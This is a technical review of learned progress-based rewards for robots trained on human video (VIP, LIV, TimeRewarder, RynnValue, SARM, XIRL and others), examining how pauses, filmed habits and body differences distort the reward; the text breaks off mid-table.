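VIP's training gives a reward of −1 for every frame before the goal, whatever the person is doing. A second spent turning a stiff knob gets the same penalty as a second spent looking out of the window. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of rewards that track progress, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that methods based on time often assume later frames are closer to completion. Counting frames also assumes that every frame brings the person closer to the goal by the same amount, so it measures value by how long the person takes to get there.

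VIP's discount of 0.98 compresses long distances. A frame n steps before the goal has a discounted distance of (1 − 0.98ⁿ)/0.02:

| Frames to the goal | Discounted distance | Reward for the next ten frames of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 50 | 31.8 | 4.1 |
| 150 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Goal never reached | 50 | 0 |

Early progress therefore receives very little reward. In a clip of 150 frames, the last ten frames receive about 17 times as much reward as the first ten. Ordinary errors in the embedding could easily hide a reward as small as 0.5.

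The distances from a trained encoder match these numbers only loosely. TimeRewarder reports that when VIP's training did produce embeddings that encoded progress, the distances looked roughly like the discounted counts multiplied by a constant. It also reports that VIP's released code and pseudocode have the same signs.

### What a delay does to earlier frames

As Verghese and Atkeson point out, a hesitation or interruption lowers the value of every frame before it. Frames after the delay keep their values, because the count runs from each frame to the end of the clip.

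Whether the filmed person's pace distorts the reward depends on discounting, because the robot's reward at each step is the change in value from the previous step. Suppose someone stops for one second in a video with 30 frames a second. Without discounting, every frame before the pause is 30 frames farther from the goal, but the values of neighboring frames still differ by 1, so the robot receives the same reward for those steps as it would without the pause.

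With VIP's discount, the same pause multiplies the reward for every earlier step by 0.98³⁰, or 0.55. A four-second pause leaves only 9% of the reward. If someone reaches for the handle, gets distracted for that long and then opens the door, the reaching earns very little reward.

Verghese and Atkeson's own reward scores each step by whether objects move as their model predicts, so a hesitation distorts the reward only at that moment. Timing still matters somewhat, because the model's input also includes the fraction of the clip that has passed, and a long pause changes that fraction for the motions around it.

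The design of their reward can also favor slower robots. The reward measures the direction objects move but not how far, and it is never negative, so a robot that takes twice as many steps to open the door can earn about twice as much before discounting.

VIP did worse than the paper's own method on real robots, but the experiment didn't vary how much the people on film hesitated, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from pace.

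### Twenty-one identical frames

Suppose a person stands still from 50 frames before the end of a clip until 30 frames before it, and all 21 frames look identical. A model that predicts the number of frames left has to predict the same number for all of them. If its training minimizes the squared error, the best prediction is the average, 40.

The frame before the pause is 51 frames from the end, and the frame after it is 29. The steps into and out of the pause therefore each count as 11 frames of progress. Without the pause, each would count as 1.

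The robot earns far too much for the movements just before and after the pause, though it earns nothing for copying the pause itself, because its camera image stays the same. If the person stopped with a hand on the handle, the robot gets a large bonus for reaching the handle, which may even be useful, but if they stopped to look at a phone, it gets the bonus for reaching whatever pose they were holding.

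VIP's loss compares neighboring frames instead of predicting a count, so it handles the pause differently. For two identical frames at distance D from the goal, the exponent in the loss is

1 + 0.98D − D = 1 − 0.02D

This is zero only at a distance of 50, the value for a goal that is never reached. Each repeated frame therefore pushes the still image's distance toward 50, as if the person would never move again.

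Each repeated pair pushes the still image outward only weakly. Without the pause, the image would have a discounted distance of 22.7. At that distance, if the neighboring frames have the right distances, the twenty repeated pairs together push it outward about 0.7 times as hard as the pair leading into the pause pulls it inward.

Frames in real pauses are rarely identical, because a head-mounted camera keeps moving slightly. An encoder that can distinguish the frames can count each frame of the pause separately. A robot's image might then score higher or lower depending on which part of the pause it resembles.

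### Wrong distances, but not human speed

Frame-count values don't make a robot move at human speed. VIP's total reward without discounting is the same however many steps the robot takes, and discounting gives faster robots more. If the distance falls evenly from 6 to 0, at a discount of 0.99, a robot that takes 50 steps gets a total of 4.7, and one that takes 100 steps gets 3.8. But TCN's reward penalized a robot for getting ahead of the person.

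However, frame counts can be misleading about which situations are close to done. A pause within one clip leaves its frames in the right order, but the order can be wrong when the encoder compares situations from different clips.

For example, people often wait for a running microwave with a hand on the handle. Suppose they wait 60 frames and then take 10 to open the door, while people who walk up to a microwave that has already finished take 40 frames to reach it and open the door. The discounted distance to the open door is 37.8 with a hand on the handle and 27.7 at the start of the walk. Unless the encoder distinguishes a running microwave from a finished one, a robot that takes hold of the handle loses about 10 points of reward, even though it is closer to opening the door.

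### Does averaging over many people help?

Averaging removes the distortion from interruptions that are equally likely at every moment. If each frame of work has a 1% chance of starting a 60-frame interruption, a frame of work takes up 1.6 frames of video on average. Without discounting, all the distances grow by 60%, so their ranking doesn't change.

But people also slow down at predictable moments, and averaging preserves any slowdown they share. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026), for example, demonstrators slowed down at grasps. The paper describes a model that predicts how fast demonstrators move. After the researchers removed each recording's overall speed, the model explained 94% of the remaining variation in recordings of remotely controlled robot arms and 92% in recordings made with handheld grippers.

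Some of that slowdown came from the equipment. When the model adjusted the remotely controlled recordings to match the pace of people using handheld grippers, the arm typically sped up by a factor of 1.57 near grasps and releases, but only 1.28 while moving between them. The time people take over a grasp therefore depends on their equipment as well as on how hard the grasp is. The study didn't cover people working with their bare hands, who may slow down at other points.

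VIP doesn't take a simple average anyway, because its loss favors slow clips over quick ones.

### Dividing by the length of the clip

TimeRewarder, which Liu and colleagues first released in September 2025, divides by the length of the video. For frames u and v in a video of T frames, the correct prediction is

(v − u)/(T − 1)

If one person does everything at half another's speed, both videos get nearly the same labels at matching stages. *PROGRESSOR* (2024) also uses relative positions, predicting where a frame falls between a starting frame and a goal frame. A version of it was trained on the human videos in EPIC-KITCHENS.

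Dividing by video length doesn't correct for uneven pace. Suppose someone opens a microwave in 60 frames and reaches the handle halfway through. If they pause there for another 60 frames, they reach the handle at 25% of the video and start pulling at 75%. The frame 24 frames from the end is at 60% without the pause and 80% with it. Normalizing therefore also distorts the frames after the pause, and it roughly halves the reward for each movement.

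TimeRewarder's training makes the pause itself less harmful. It uses pairs of frames in both orders, so the labels for two identical frames cancel out and standing still earns 0 reward. It also samples pairs with a gap of Δ frames in proportion to 1/Δ, which favors short gaps. In a long clip with the 21-frame pause, the step into the pause should therefore count as about 5.8 frames of progress instead of 11. This estimate is calculated from the sampling rule, not measured.

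Liu and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which the same image appears at different stages of a task. A hand near a drawer may be about to open it, with four steps left, or may be withdrawing after putting something inside, with one step left. A model that sees only one image at a time predicts the average, 2.5, for both. They suggest giving it several recent frames, which would separate the two cases. If the person pauses, however, the extra frames could help the model estimate how long the person has been standing still.

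TimeRewarder's main results on Meta-World don't test how people's pace affects the reward, because the videos show a scripted robot, which doesn't get distracted as people do. For three tasks, Liu and colleagues did use human video, training the reward on 20 videos of people and one of the simulated robot. Success was low with either source alone and much higher with both. When they already had 100 robot videos, adding the human ones made learning slightly faster but left the final performance about the same. The people were filmed doing copies of the robot's tasks, so they probably hesitated less than people in everyday footage.

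*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) presents a model that also predicts relative progress between frames. Its estimates stayed consistent when the researchers sampled frames at intervals from 10 to 100, and they take this as evidence that the model separates physical progress from duration. But sampling fewer frames speeds up the whole video evenly, so a pause that takes up a third of the original video still takes up a third of the sampled one.

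### RynnValue counts seconds

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnValue*, reject normalization. The halfway point is much closer to the end in a ten-second task than in a two-minute one, so they train their model to predict the number of seconds left. They used more than 7,000 hours of video, mostly of real and simulated robots. EgoDex, a collection of first-person human video, supplied 338,234 of the original recordings, about a fifth of them.

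Huang and colleagues removed movements that came after the task was complete. Where a dataset marked subtasks, they also split long recordings, so a delay in one subtask no longer affected the labels for the subtask before it. They didn't split EgoDex this way, so a pause in the middle of a human recording still has its full effect on the labels.

They also gave the model frames out of order and at irregular intervals, so that it couldn't infer the remaining time from a frame's place in the sequence. They scored how well the model ranked robot attempts by quality, with 1 meaning perfect agreement with the correct ranking and 0 meaning no relationship. Without the shuffling, the score fell from 0.704 to 0.159. Shuffling makes the model use the images, but it doesn't remove hesitations from the labels the model learns to predict.

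The model's input also indicates which kind of body is doing the task, so it could learn that people and robots take different amounts of time. Huang and colleagues didn't test this separately.

There is only modest evidence that predicting seconds works better than predicting normalized progress. In RynnValue's comparison, seconds scored 0.704 and normalized progress scored 0.667, but each did better on three of the six datasets. The score depended mainly on the final frame of each attempt, so it barely reflects pauses in the middle.

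RynnValue has a stronger safeguard in its reward. Huang and colleagues give the robot −1 for each step before a person confirms success, and add a potential-based reward calculated from the predicted seconds. The penalty defines the task, so in principle errors in the predicted seconds can slow learning but don't change which policy is best.

Across four real tasks, robots that practiced with this reward succeeded 72.5% of the time on average, compared with 52.5% for those using Robometer, a model that predicts normalized progress. When robots trained on existing recordings instead, the averages were 82.5% with this reward and 63.8% with Robometer. The robots didn't slow down to a demonstrator's pace. After training on recordings, successful attempts at putting bread in a basket averaged 16.8 short action sequences, compared with 24.8 for a robot trained only to imitate. The penalty for each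 step also encourages speed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the predicted seconds.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels assume people and robots try to finish about as quickly as possible. Someone carrying a full cup slowly to avoid spilling violates that assumption without making a mistake.

### Labeling stages instead of frames

Measuring progress in seconds or as a fraction of the video may not be enough for a task like folding a T-shirt, because flattening the shirt can take one movement or many, depending on how it lies at the start. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *SARM* that labels based on a frame's position in the video could give a fully flattened shirt a progress score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

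People marked where each stage of the task began and ended, and each stage counts toward the score in proportion to the average share of time it took across all recordings. If flattening takes 40% of the time on average, the end of flattening always scores 0.4, even in a recording where it took 80%. A delay during flattening therefore can't change the scores for folding.

Within each stage, the score still rises by the same amount with every frame, so a pause halfway through flattening distorts the scores around it. Each stage's share of the total score also depends on the average time people spend on it, so a stage that everyone dawdles over counts for more.

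Chen and colleagues' model correctly classified 35 of 36 robot attempts by outcome. ReWiND, which uses frame positions as labels, classified 27 correctly, and LIV classified 24. REDS, another model based on stages, also classified 27 correctly, so dividing a task into stages doesn't guarantee a better reward.

They then used SARM to give more weight to recorded actions that made progress. A robot trained this way folded a flattened shirt in 83% of attempts, compared with 8% when all actions counted equally. This is strong evidence for weighting the actions, but it doesn't separate the benefit of stage labels from that of having any useful reward. The recordings were also of robots, not people.

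Stage labels take human work. *Grana* (2026) reports a test with 12 annotators and 100 recordings, in which marking stages took 1.1 minutes per minute of video and scoring progress directly took 2.6. But stage boundaries don't show when something goes wrong in the middle of a stage. When annotators also marked the quality of the actions, the time rose to 1.5 minutes.

SARM needs new annotations and training for every task. *SARM2* (2026) replaces SARM's task-specific stages with 21 basic actions that recur across tasks. *RoboLongR* (2026) sets stage boundaries by events such as a gripper closing, an object moving or the robot letting go. Such events could also divide human video without relying on elapsed time, if software can detect them reliably.

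### Changing the speed of the footage

A direct test would add or remove pauses in human videos, retrain the reward and measure how the distances change. The closest experiments change the speed of robot demonstrations and use them to train policies. *TempoVLA* (2026) uses demonstrations at half to double their original speed to teach a robot to work at a requested pace. *RePace* (2026) speeds up selected parts of demonstrations so that the robot works faster.

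Huey and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of pace by changing the timing of a demonstration that served as a reward. However, they used an existing image encoder, so their results don't show how much a pause in human video changes an encoder such as VIP.

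## How do people's task habits, and the choice of what is filmed, enter the reward?

Even perfectly paced footage would show particular people doing what they usually do, in familiar rooms, at times when they agreed to wear a camera. VIP learned from Ego4D and LIV from EPIC-KITCHENS, so any human habits in their rewards come from those two collections.

### Who wore the cameras

For *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021), teams in nine countries collected 3,670 hours of video from 931 people in 74 cities. The teams recruited people through word of mouth, advertisements and community bulletin boards, and some looked for bakers, carpenters or mechanics. A US government survey of how people spend their time guided the choice of activities. For most of the footage, people wore a camera for one to ten hours and went about their day without being told what to do.

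Grauman and colleagues list several biases in their footage. The camera wearers mostly lived in cities or college towns. The pandemic kept people at home, so the footage contains a lot of cooking, cleaning and crafts. Camera batteries didn't last all day, so the videos tend to show the more active parts of the day.

VIP was trained on 4.3 million frames of Ego4D video, which at 30 frames a second would come to about 40 hours, or roughly 1% of the dataset.

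For EPIC-KITCHENS, Damen, Doughty and colleagues asked 32 unpaid volunteers in Bristol, Toronto, Catania and Seattle to film every visit to their own kitchen for at least three days in a row (*The EPIC-KITCHENS Dataset*, 2020). The volunteers had to be alone, so the videos don't show one person handing another a plate. LIV used a later, larger version, which *Continuous Human Action Recognition for Human-Machine Interaction* (2022) describes as having 45 kitchens, 700 videos and over 100 hours of footage.

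### Who decided where a task ends

The EPIC-KITCHENS volunteers later watched their own videos and described their actions aloud in short phrases such as "wash carrot". For each action, four online workers then marked the start and end. Damen and colleagues used the times from the worker who agreed best with the others, and extended the segment to cover a second worker's times if they were close enough. The average segment lasted 3.7 seconds.

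LIV uses the last frame of a segment as the goal image. When a segment combines two workers' times, it ends at the later of their two end times, and by then the person may have moved on to the next action. In one volunteer's narration, "take milk" directly follows "open fridge", and 24% of all segments overlap with another one. People usually open a fridge as part of a larger task, so a goal image for "open fridge" could show a hand already reaching for the milk. A robot that opened the fridge and stopped would then fall slightly short of the goal.

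The volunteers also mentioned opening things more often than closing them. Damen and colleagues attribute this to the volunteers' attention having moved to the next goal. If someone shuts a cupboard without mentioning it, no segment ends with that cupboard shut. LIV therefore had fewer goal images of closed things than it would have had if the volunteers had mentioned every closing.

Despite this imbalance, LIV could distinguish opening from closing, at least in a few examples. Ma and colleagues ran it on uncut videos in which a robot opens something, such as a fridge, and then closes it. The goal image came from the end of the video, while the caption described the opening. The curves for the image and the caption moved in opposite directions, as they should.

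### Habits that fit into a few seconds

Some sequences of actions recur throughout EPIC-KITCHENS. People peel a vegetable and then cut it or throw something away, pour and then mix, or turn on a tap and then wash. Whole routines vary more. One volunteer made a similar breakfast on four days, but prepared coffee on only two and spent most of one morning washing and tidying.

VIP's clips last at most five seconds, and each of LIV's segments covers a single narrated action. The reward can therefore reflect how people approach a handle, which part of a pan they grip and what they do with their other hand. But such footage contains little evidence that people lay the table before they serve the soup, so a robot that reversed the order shouldn't lose much reward.

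People's knowledge of their own kitchens can also get into the reward. Someone who wants a cup usually knows which cupboard to open, so footage of a closed cupboard door is often followed a second or two later by a cup in the person's hand. The door doesn't show what's behind it, so a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen could earn reward for approaching a similar door even if the cupboard holds only flour. Damen and colleagues note that unscripted footage includes people searching for things. This should weaken the effect, but nobody has measured how much searching ends up in the training clips.

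### Why the training contains no failures

People on film also drop things, change their minds and give up. Failures are missing from VIP's training mainly because the goal is always a later frame of the same clip, so every clip reaches its goal. If someone struggles with a jar and puts it down unopened, the clip becomes a successful example of putting down a closed jar.

Without clips of people trying and failing to reach a goal, an encoder has to score a failed attempt by its resemblance to successful ones. Suppose that in every clip where a hand is just short of a microwave handle, the door is open 20 frames later. The discounted distance to the open door is then 16.6. A robot's gripper reaches the same position, but half the time it slips off, and when it slips the robot never gets the door open. A goal that is never reached has a distance of 50, so the correct distance for this robot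 is about 33, halfway between 16.6 and 50, but nothing in the footage would raise the score from 16.6 toward that value.

VIP trains on frames that are supposed to be far from the goal, but it takes them from other videos. Most of these frames show a different room and different objects, so the encoder can distinguish them from the goal without using the hand or the handle. It can learn that a pot of soup is far from an open microwave without learning that a near miss at opening the microwave is also far from the goal.

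Adding videos of failures would be of limited help because VIP would take the last frame of each failed clip as that clip's goal. A failed attempt to open a microwave would be contrasted with an open door only when training happened to draw it as an extra pair for a clip of someone opening a similar microwave. To use failures well, training would need information about what the person was trying to do. EPIC-KITCHENS comes closer to providing this than Ego4D because its volunteers narrated their own actions, while hired annotators described what they saw in Ego4D. However, EPIC-KITCHENS asked its volunteers for phrases like "open drawer", which do not indicate whether the action worked.

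### Rewarding any visible change

When someone is cooking or cleaning, the scene usually looks less and less like it did at the start. An encoder trained on such footage can also easily score visible change as progress, even when the task has not advanced.

Ma and colleagues found this problem in R3M while testing LIV. They gave a planner in the simulated kitchen a sentence as its goal, and the planner used each model's reward to choose the robot's actions. They then repeated the test with random sentences instead of the correct ones.

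| Reward | Success with the correct sentence | Success with a random sentence |
|---|---|---|
| R3M, human video only | 8.8% | 12.1% |
| R3M, adapted to the simulated kitchen | 16.1% | 0% |
| LIV, human video only | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| LIV, adapted to the simulated kitchen | 20.0% | 0% |

With R3M's original reward, the planner did no better when the sentence was correct than when it was not. R3M's training raises the score for later frames, which usually show more change. Ma and colleagues conclude that its reward gave a higher score to any action that changed the scene. The planner began each search with a fixed movement that brought the arm close to the right object, so changing something was sometimes enough to complete the task.

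LIV didn't have this bias, but before adaptation its captions gave the planner almost no guidance in this kitchen. After adaptation, both models depended on the sentence, so the connection between the words and the task came largely from robot recordings. Goal images may work better than captions here, since LIV's curves for images were smoother before adaptation.

### Doing and undoing

Ma and colleagues list VIP's symmetric distance among its limitations, because getting from one image to another may be much easier than getting back.

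A symmetric distance assumes that an action is as easy to undo as to do, and human footage can't correct this error when people only ever do the action in one direction. Suppose people in the videos take ten frames to crack an egg on purpose, which gives a discounted distance of 9.1. Nobody on film uncracks an egg, so the footage has no examples from which to learn a different distance for the reverse. If a robot's goal image shows whole eggs in a rack and it breaks one, the value should fall from 0 to −50, because the robot can never reach the goal again. With a symmetric distance, the value falls only to −9.1, so the reward treats an irreversible accident as a small setback.

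The distance can also be wrong when people both open and close doors. If pulling a door open takes 30 frames and pushing it shut takes 10, the correct distances are 22.7 and 9.1, but VIP has to use the same number for both.

Ma and colleagues say they didn't see the symmetry affect performance, but their tests were unlikely to reveal an effect because they used tasks that a person can undo in seconds, such as opening a microwave or folding a towel. They suggest using a quasimetric instead, which would let the encoder treat going from a cracked egg to a whole one as a longer distance than the reverse. The encoder would still have to learn that difference in training.

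### Does a match with hand-written rewards show human intuition?

Ma and colleagues take a more favorable view of what VIP learned from people. For 8 of the 12 simulated tasks, its rewards correlated highly with the hand-written ones from at least one of three camera positions. The R² was as high as 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match. They conclude that when VIP solves a task, the way it does so "matches *human* intuition".

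The count of eight tasks is weaker evidence than it seems, because a task counted if the correlation was high for any one of its three cameras. Twelve tasks and three cameras make 36 combinations, and anywhere from 8 to 24 of them could have high correlations.

The hand-written reward measures the arm as well as the task. Two of its four terms measure how far the arm is from its target position and whether it is approaching the object. Only these two terms can change until the arm moves the object. VIP's goal image also shows the arm in its final position, so the camera image looks more like the goal image as the arm gets closer to that position. Both rewards could therefore rise together before the microwave door moves.

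The arm can't fully explain VIP's correlation with the hand-written rewards, because R3M had goal images with the same arm in them and its rewards correlated much less. This comparison isn't quite even, since the researchers plotted each encoder on the runs its own reward produced, and VIP's runs succeeded more often. But the planner using VIP also moved objects closer to their target positions, so VIP's reward must have responded to the objects to some extent. Correlating VIP's reward with the two object terms alone would give a clearer answer.

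Even a perfect correlation between VIP's reward and the hand-written one wouldn't show that VIP had learned a specifically human notion of the task. The hand-written reward reflects engineers' intuition about how a robot arm should open a microwave. If the two rewards agree, the simplest explanation is that both track the state of the microwave. The habits of the people in Ego4D would show up where the rewards disagree, for instance if VIP scored a good push lower because people usually pull.

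### The hat that went too high

In one example from the LIV paper, the reward seems to reflect the quality of a movement. A robot puts a hat on a bottle in a video unlike any in LIV's training data. LIV's measure of distance to the goal falls overall but rises for a while in the middle, whether the goal is given as an image or a caption. Ma and colleagues saw that the robot lifted the hat higher than it needed to in that part of the video, and they interpreted the rise as a sign of suboptimal action.

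The example counts against the worry that these rewards simply follow elapsed time. A score that did so would have kept improving during the lift, so LIV was responding to something in the picture.

The bump could have at least three causes. A hat held too high has farther to travel to the bottle, so a correct value would get worse. People putting a hat on something probably don't lift it that high, so a score for resemblance to ordinary human movement would also get worse. The hat is also farther from its position in the goal image, so simply comparing the current image with the goal image could produce the same bump, at least in the curve for the goal image.

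Adding an obstacle would help distinguish these explanations. If a tall box stood between the hat and the bottle, the robot would have to lift the hat high, and a correct cost should fall during the lift. If the cost still rose, LIV would be penalizing an unusual movement or an unfamiliar picture rather than a wasted movement. Retraining LIV with videos of people who always lift hats high could help tell those two apart. Ma and colleagues noticed the bump in a single video and then looked for its cause, so the example is better treated as a hypothesis than as evidence for any of the three explanations.

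### Modeling many purposes at once

Contrastive training blends people who want different things. Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, try to keep their purposes apart. They train an intention-conditioned value function, which estimates how likely someone is to see one thing if they are trying to achieve another. It is defined as

V(s, s₊, z) = E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s₊) ]

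where s is the current situation, s₊ is a possible outcome and z is an intention. The term 1(sₜ = s₊) is 1 whenever the outcome occurs and 0 otherwise, and the average assumes that the person acts in the best possible way for the intention. For example, V could estimate how likely a person at the microwave is to end up holding a bowl (s₊) while trying to open the door (z). VIP has only one slot for both, because its goal is also the outcome it measures.

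The footage doesn't say what anyone intended, so Ghosh and colleagues use any frame in the dataset as a possible intention. For each recorded step from s to s′, they ask whether it would have been a good step for someone who wanted to reach that frame. They measure this with the step's advantage:

A = r(s) + γV(s′, z, z) − V(s, z, z)

where r(s) is 1 at the intended frame and 0 elsewhere, and V(s, z, z) is the estimated value of s for reaching it. If the advantage is positive, the step brought the person closer than expected. The training then adjusts V(s, s₊, z) to agree with the estimate at the next frame, and multiplies the squared error by α if the advantage is positive or zero and by 1 − α if it is negative, with α between 0.5 and 1.

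Suppose four out of five people at the microwave turn away to fetch a bowl, and the fifth reaches for the handle. If α is 0.9 and the intention is an open microwave, reaching for the handle has a weight of 0.9 and turning away has a weight of 0.1. The person who reaches for the handle then contributes 0.9 of a total weight of 1.3, or 69%, instead of the 20% they would contribute if all five were weighted equally. If the intention is a bowl in the hand, the weights are reversed. The model can therefore learn about both intentions from the same five clips. As α approaches 1, the values approach those of the best recorded behavior.

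Ghosh and colleagues' method can draw outcomes and intentions from anywhere in the dataset, whereas VIP takes its goal from the same clip. The method's estimates also build on one another, so it can combine one person walking to the microwave with another opening the door. Ghosh and colleagues class VIP with methods that predict what happens under the behavior policy, and say that theirs also covers many other policies. VIP's original theory is not limited to the behavior policy, but the criticism is largely fair because VIP's actual loss favors the slow routes people took.

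Like QRL, the method can overrate a step that turned out well by luck, because it scores each step by the one result that followed. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this optimistic bias and say it caused no major problems in their experiments. The method also can't give extra weight to steps that nobody took.

It also supplies less than VIP does. Ghosh and colleagues build the value from three parts:

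V(s, s₊, z) = φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s₊)

Here φ and ψ are lists of numbers representing the current situation and the outcome, and T is a grid of numbers representing the intention. After training, they keep only φ and pass it to an ordinary reinforcement learner, which still needs someone to supply the reward. They prove that a weighted sum of the numbers in φ can closely approximate the value function for any reward, provided the three parts fit the true function well and the learner acts on one of the modeled intentions.

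In the experiments, these features improved later reinforcement learning. The training data included videos of differently shaped agents in the simulated XMagical benchmark and YouTube videos of Atari games. Neither includes housework, so the results don't show how well the method would separate people's purposes in a real kitchen.

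## What happens to the reward when the robot's body differs from a human's?

A robot's gripper doesn't look like a human hand, so an encoder trained on videos of people may represent images of the gripper poorly. The gripper doesn't move like a hand either, so the way people do a task may be slow or impossible for the robot. The encoder may also have learned to estimate progress partly from the hand, because a hand reaches, grips and lets go in nearly every clip. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unsolved or make them worse.

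### Showing the encoder a robot

Sermanet and colleagues dealt with the difference in appearance by including robot arms in the footage that trained TCN's encoder. The arms handled cups for about 20 minutes and didn't have to pour successfully. They found these clips important for matching human pours with robot pours, and thought it unrealistic to expect good results without footage of the robot's own arm. Their main results don't include an encoder trained without the clips, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

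TCN may have trouble matching people to robots without such clips, and perhaps even with them, because every triplet in its loss comes from a single recording, so training never compares a person with a robot. An encoder could satisfy the loss while placing all robot images in a separate region of the embedding space. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that the encoder still aligns different bodies because they do similar things and look somewhat alike.

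One experiment gives a rough measure of how well a network can match human poses to a robot's joint positions. The network learned to predict the joint positions from pictures of the robot, and was then tested on pictures of people. Its error was 38.8%, not much better than the 42.4% for random poses. Adding time-contrastive training on videos of both people and robots lowered the error to 32.1%. No network could have reached zero, because the correct answers came from people imitating the robot, and they didn't all imitate it the same way.

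If the encoder misreads the robot's body, the harm also depends on whether the goal image shows a robot or a human. In VIP's tests in the simulated kitchen and on the real arm, the goal images came from robot demonstrations. The gripper therefore appeared in both the current image and the goal image, so much of the encoder's error could cancel out.

A goal image of a human hand would remove that protection. Suppose an encoder represents each image with two numbers, one for the work left to do and one for the kind of body, and the second number differs by 4 between hands and grippers. With a gripper in the goal image, the robot's distance to the goal falls from 3 to 0 over the task, giving a total reward of 3. With a hand in the goal image, the distance falls from √(3² + 4²) = 5 to 4, giving a total reward of 1, and the reward for the last third of the work is only 0.12 instead of 1. Squared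 distances avoid this particular problem because the difference in bodies then adds the same 16 at every step.

### What LIV's adaptation mixes together

Adapting LIV with captioned robot recordings from the simulated kitchen made its reward much more useful for planning from sentences. Ma and colleagues ran the same test in Meta-World, and repeated both tests with CLIP, the encoder LIV started from.

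| Reward model | Success in the simulated kitchen | Success in Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| LIV, before adaptation | 1.3% | 29.7% |
| LIV, after adaptation | 20.0% | 55.2% |
| CLIP, before adaptation | 0% | 18.2% |
| CLIP, adapted with LIV's loss | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| CLIP, adapted with its own loss | 3.2% | 30.7% |

We can't tell from LIV's improvement how much the difference between human and robot bodies mattered, because other things changed too. LIV had learned from videos of real kitchens filmed with head-worn cameras, while the new recordings had computer-generated images, a fixed camera and the simulator's own objects and sentences. Ma and colleagues blame the "real-to-sim domain gap" for LIV's difficulty in connecting sentences to the simulated kitchen.

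The results for CLIP also suggest that the robot's body was not the main problem. CLIP had never trained on the order of frames in human video, yet adapting it with LIV's loss raised its success by 15 points in the kitchen and 27 in Meta-World. LIV gained 19 and 26 points. The two models may have improved for different reasons, but adaptation would produce similar gains if it mainly taught them about the simulator and its tasks.

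LIV's results on real robot videos support the same conclusion. Before adaptation, its distances fell as robots made progress in several videos, although Ma and colleagues also report failures. In a separate test on a real arm that put fruit in pots and trays, adaptation raised the success of imitation policies by more than 40% relative to the unadapted encoder. That test used no simulated images, but the camera, objects and captions changed along with the body, and the policies used LIV for vision instead of reward.

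A cleaner experiment would compare LIV's scores for animations of a human hand and a gripper doing the same tasks in the same simulated kitchen. Any difference in the scores would then come from the difference between the hand and the gripper.

### Routes that only a hand can take

Suppose a microwave has both a shallow recess for the fingertips and a button that releases the door. The door is open 10 frames after people put their fingers in the recess, or 20 frames after they reach for the button. With VIP's discount, the distance to the open door is 9.1 for the recess and 16.6 for the button.

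The robot's gripper is too thick to fit in the recess, so its correct distance there is 50, the value for a goal it never reaches. If pressing the button and opening the door takes the robot 40 frames, its correct distance at the button is 27.7. But under the values learned from human video, a gripper at the recess loses 7.5 points of reward by moving to the button.

Better recognition of the gripper wouldn't help. The more closely the encoder matches the gripper to a hand, the closer the value it assigns to the gripper's position will be to the value for a hand there. An encoder that failed to match them would assign the recess a lower value, but only by accident.

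XIRL, the method of Zakka and colleagues, compares the videos of different bodies directly, by matching a frame to another video and back again. For a frame with embedding V_t, the match is a weighted average of the frames U_k in the other video:

Ũ = Σ α_k U_k, with α_k proportional to e^(−‖V_t − U_k‖²)

The closest frames get the most weight. The return step weights frames in the same way, and the loss is low when that step leads back to the starting frame.

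For example, a person's video has four frames with embeddings 0, 2, 4 and 6, and a robot's has four at 10, 12, 14 and 16. The robot frame closest to the person's second frame is the one at 10, and the human frame closest to that is the fourth. The loss is the squared difference in frame number, (4 − 2)² = 4. If the robot's frames move to 0, 2, 4 and 6, the loss drops to almost nothing. It stays low if the robot is slower and has two frames at each point. XIRL's loss therefore penalizes an encoder that embeds people and robots separately, whereas TCN's allows it.

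But a low loss doesn't guarantee a correct match. If the encoder placed the robot's frames in reverse, at 6, 4, 2 and 0, the loss would be just as low. The method therefore depends on objects looking similar at the same stage of the task.

Zakka and colleagues built a two-dimensional simulation called X-MAGICAL to test the method. An agent has to push three pieces of debris into a marked zone. The agent is either one of three sticks of different lengths or a gripper with two arms. The long stick can sweep up all three pieces at once, while the short stick and the gripper often have to move them one by one. On average, the gripper took 2.3 times as much time as the long stick.

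The researchers recorded 1,000 successful demonstrations per agent. They trained the encoder on three of the agents and used the resulting reward to teach the fourth. This reward was the negative squared distance between the current embedding and the average final embedding in the demonstrations. The unfamiliar agents learned clearly better with XIRL's reward than with the other learned rewards, including TCN's, and in some cases they learned faster than with the simulator's true but sparse reward.

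The comparison with TCN used the single-camera version, whose reward had already failed to teach a real arm to pour, so it is little evidence of how the two-camera version would have done. The gripper's success is also less surprising than it seems, because the encoder had already been trained on the short stick's videos, which included scenes with only some of the debris in the zone.

Human videos may lack the intermediate scenes that a robot produces. If people always scoop up five pens together, no human frame shows two pens in the cup and three on the table. A gripper that moves one pen at a time produces such scenes, and the round trip can't place them correctly because they have no proper match in the human videos.

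XIRL did transfer from people to a robot arm in one simulated pushing task, though Zakka and colleagues didn't train a real robot. The encoder learned only from real human videos, and the reward's goal came from human videos too. The arm learned faster with this reward than with the sparse one or with RLV, an earlier method that requires people to pair human and robot frames by hand. The comparison with RLV is less direct because RLV's results come from its original paper, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm.

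XIRL also assumes that all its videos show success. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) studies this approach on video collections that include failures.

### Painting out the hand

Another approach is to remove the body from the images before they reach the encoder. Chang, Prakash and Gupta (2023), in *Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos*, measured how this affects a learned reward. Using 1,028 EPIC-KITCHENS clips of people opening drawers, cupboards and fridges, they trained models to predict from one image how much of the clip had passed.

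One model saw the original images. A second model saw images in which software had removed the hand and filled in the scene behind it, partly by copying from earlier frames. A third saw the same edited images with a green dot added where the hand's highest point had been.

The researchers then tested the models on 25 recordings of a mechanical grabber, the kind people use to pick things up without bending. They scored each model by the rank correlation between its predictions and the order of the frames, where 1 is perfect.

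| What the model sees | Drawer | Cupboard | Fridge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
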